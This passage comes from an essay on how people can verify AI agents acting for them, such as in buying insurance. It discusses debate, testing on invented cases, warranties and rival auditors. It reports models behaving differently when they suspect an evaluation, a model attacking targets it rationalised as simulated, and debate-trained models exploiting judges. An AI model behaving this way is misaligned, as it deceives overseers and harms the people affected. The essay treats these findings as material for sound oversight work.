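The comparison is a little unfair to single advisers, because the adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for the false statement as often as for the true one. A decent insurance agent would not do that. The result shows that people can't tell a good adviser from a bad one by listening to only one of them, and that they do somewhat better when they hear both. It doesn't show that people should ignore advice.

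Judges who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Discussion among several judges didn't reliably help. When the judges in a group were AI models of the same kind, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a wrong minority corrected itself. The opposite happened in groups of different models.

Debate also takes time to read. Six turns of 100 words make 600 words for one decision, which is a lot for a small purchase. Another AI model could read the debate for users, but the results are mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and others, who found that models trained to win debates got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

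### Three thousand invented houses

A tester can run the same AI model thousands of times before anyone relies on it. This gives users an advantage that the peasants did not have with Bonaparte, who became president only once. Nobody could find out in advance what he would do with an army and no Assembly.

Insurance is hard to judge because nobody knows which agent chose well until the pipes leak. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing houses, deciding which have old pipes, and working out the better policy for each one before the agent starts. If the agent chooses correctly for 3,000 such houses in a row, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it would choose wrongly in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases.

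The tester can also give the agent the same house twice and change only which insurer pays the provider a commission. If the agent's choice keeps changing with the commission, the commission is the cause, and the tester has found divergence, not just error. Historians cannot run this kind of test on the coup of 1851. Kolt also mentions an experiment in which researchers built deceptive models to see whether safety training would remove the deception.

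The advantage shrinks if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's December 2026 report found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, though this doesn't show how often its behaviour changed. In Anthropic's own audit, investigators looked inside the model and found signs that such suspicions had influenced its behaviour in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about whether the suspicions made the model behave better or worse.

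A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave badly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of AISI's July test and found that the model often convinced itself, for reasons that didn't hold up, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence against a model, whatever it believed at the time.

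Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. An agent that takes a commission when it may be under observation will probably take one at other times. An agent that refuses may be honest, or it may be refusing only because it suspects a test. The French had watched Bonaparte for three years before the coup, but he knew they were watching and still needed them.

Suspicion matters less if tests look like ordinary work, and a shopping test is easier to disguise than a cyberattack test. A tester could have the agent insure a real house with a real insurer and real money, much as restaurant inspectors book under another name. This would be slower and more expensive than inventing 3,000 houses, but even a few dozen such purchases could show whether the agent behaves the same way with real houses as with invented ones.

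### Who checks the checkers?

The auditor, the second agent, the tester and the lawyer are also representatives of the household, which can't judge their work any better than it can judge the first agent's. Villagers under the Commune's plan would have had the same problem. They would have elected a delegate to the district assembly, which would then have chosen a deputy to send to Paris, and they would have had to rely on the delegate to know whether the deputy deserved recall.

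The chain can end at a question the household can answer. Rauba and colleagues mention the warranty on a used car, which works as a signal because offering it is expensive for anyone who sells bad cars. A provider could likewise promise to pay for any slow leak that its agent had left uninsured. On a house with an old pipe and the £300 policy, the promise would cost the provider £60 a year on average, twice the £30 it earns in commission. A provider whose agent buys the £340 policy for such houses would pay nothing. So a provider that knew its agent was bad couldn't afford to make the promise, and the household would only need to know whether someone had paid for the leak.

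A warranty also creates a bias, because the provider's safest course is to buy the £340 policy for everybody, even for the house with new pipes, where it isn't worth the extra cost. The household also has to trust that the company will still exist when the pipe bursts and that a court will enforce the promise. But it was already relying on courts, and a court doesn't gain from siding with a provider the way an agent gains from a commission.

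Rivalry among checkers can help where nobody offers a warranty. The two parties in the American printers' union watched each other, so an ordinary member didn't have to read the accounts to hear about a scandal. A user who can't evaluate an audit can also notice when two auditors disagree. This works only if the auditors are really rivals. Two auditors who both need the same company's permission to publish, or two checking agents built on the same model, may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

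If checkers publish their methods, more rivals can check their work. Carro and colleagues released their data and code, so a sceptic can rerun their experiments without asking them. An auditor could also let outsiders slip known mistakes into the records it examines, then publish how many it finds, much as AISI tested its monitor on known cases of cheating. The household could understand "found 46 of 50" without understanding the mistakes themselves. Some test cases would have to stay secret, though, or providers would train their agents to pass them.

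Most of these methods depend on a fact that eventually comes out, such as a repair bill, a commission or a planted mistake, so they work much less well for a political agent. A checker could establish that the agent that voted for Margaret's pension took no money and had read her notes correctly. But no later fact will show that it voted the wrong way, and a tester who invented 3,000 users like Margaret would also have to invent what each of them ought to want.
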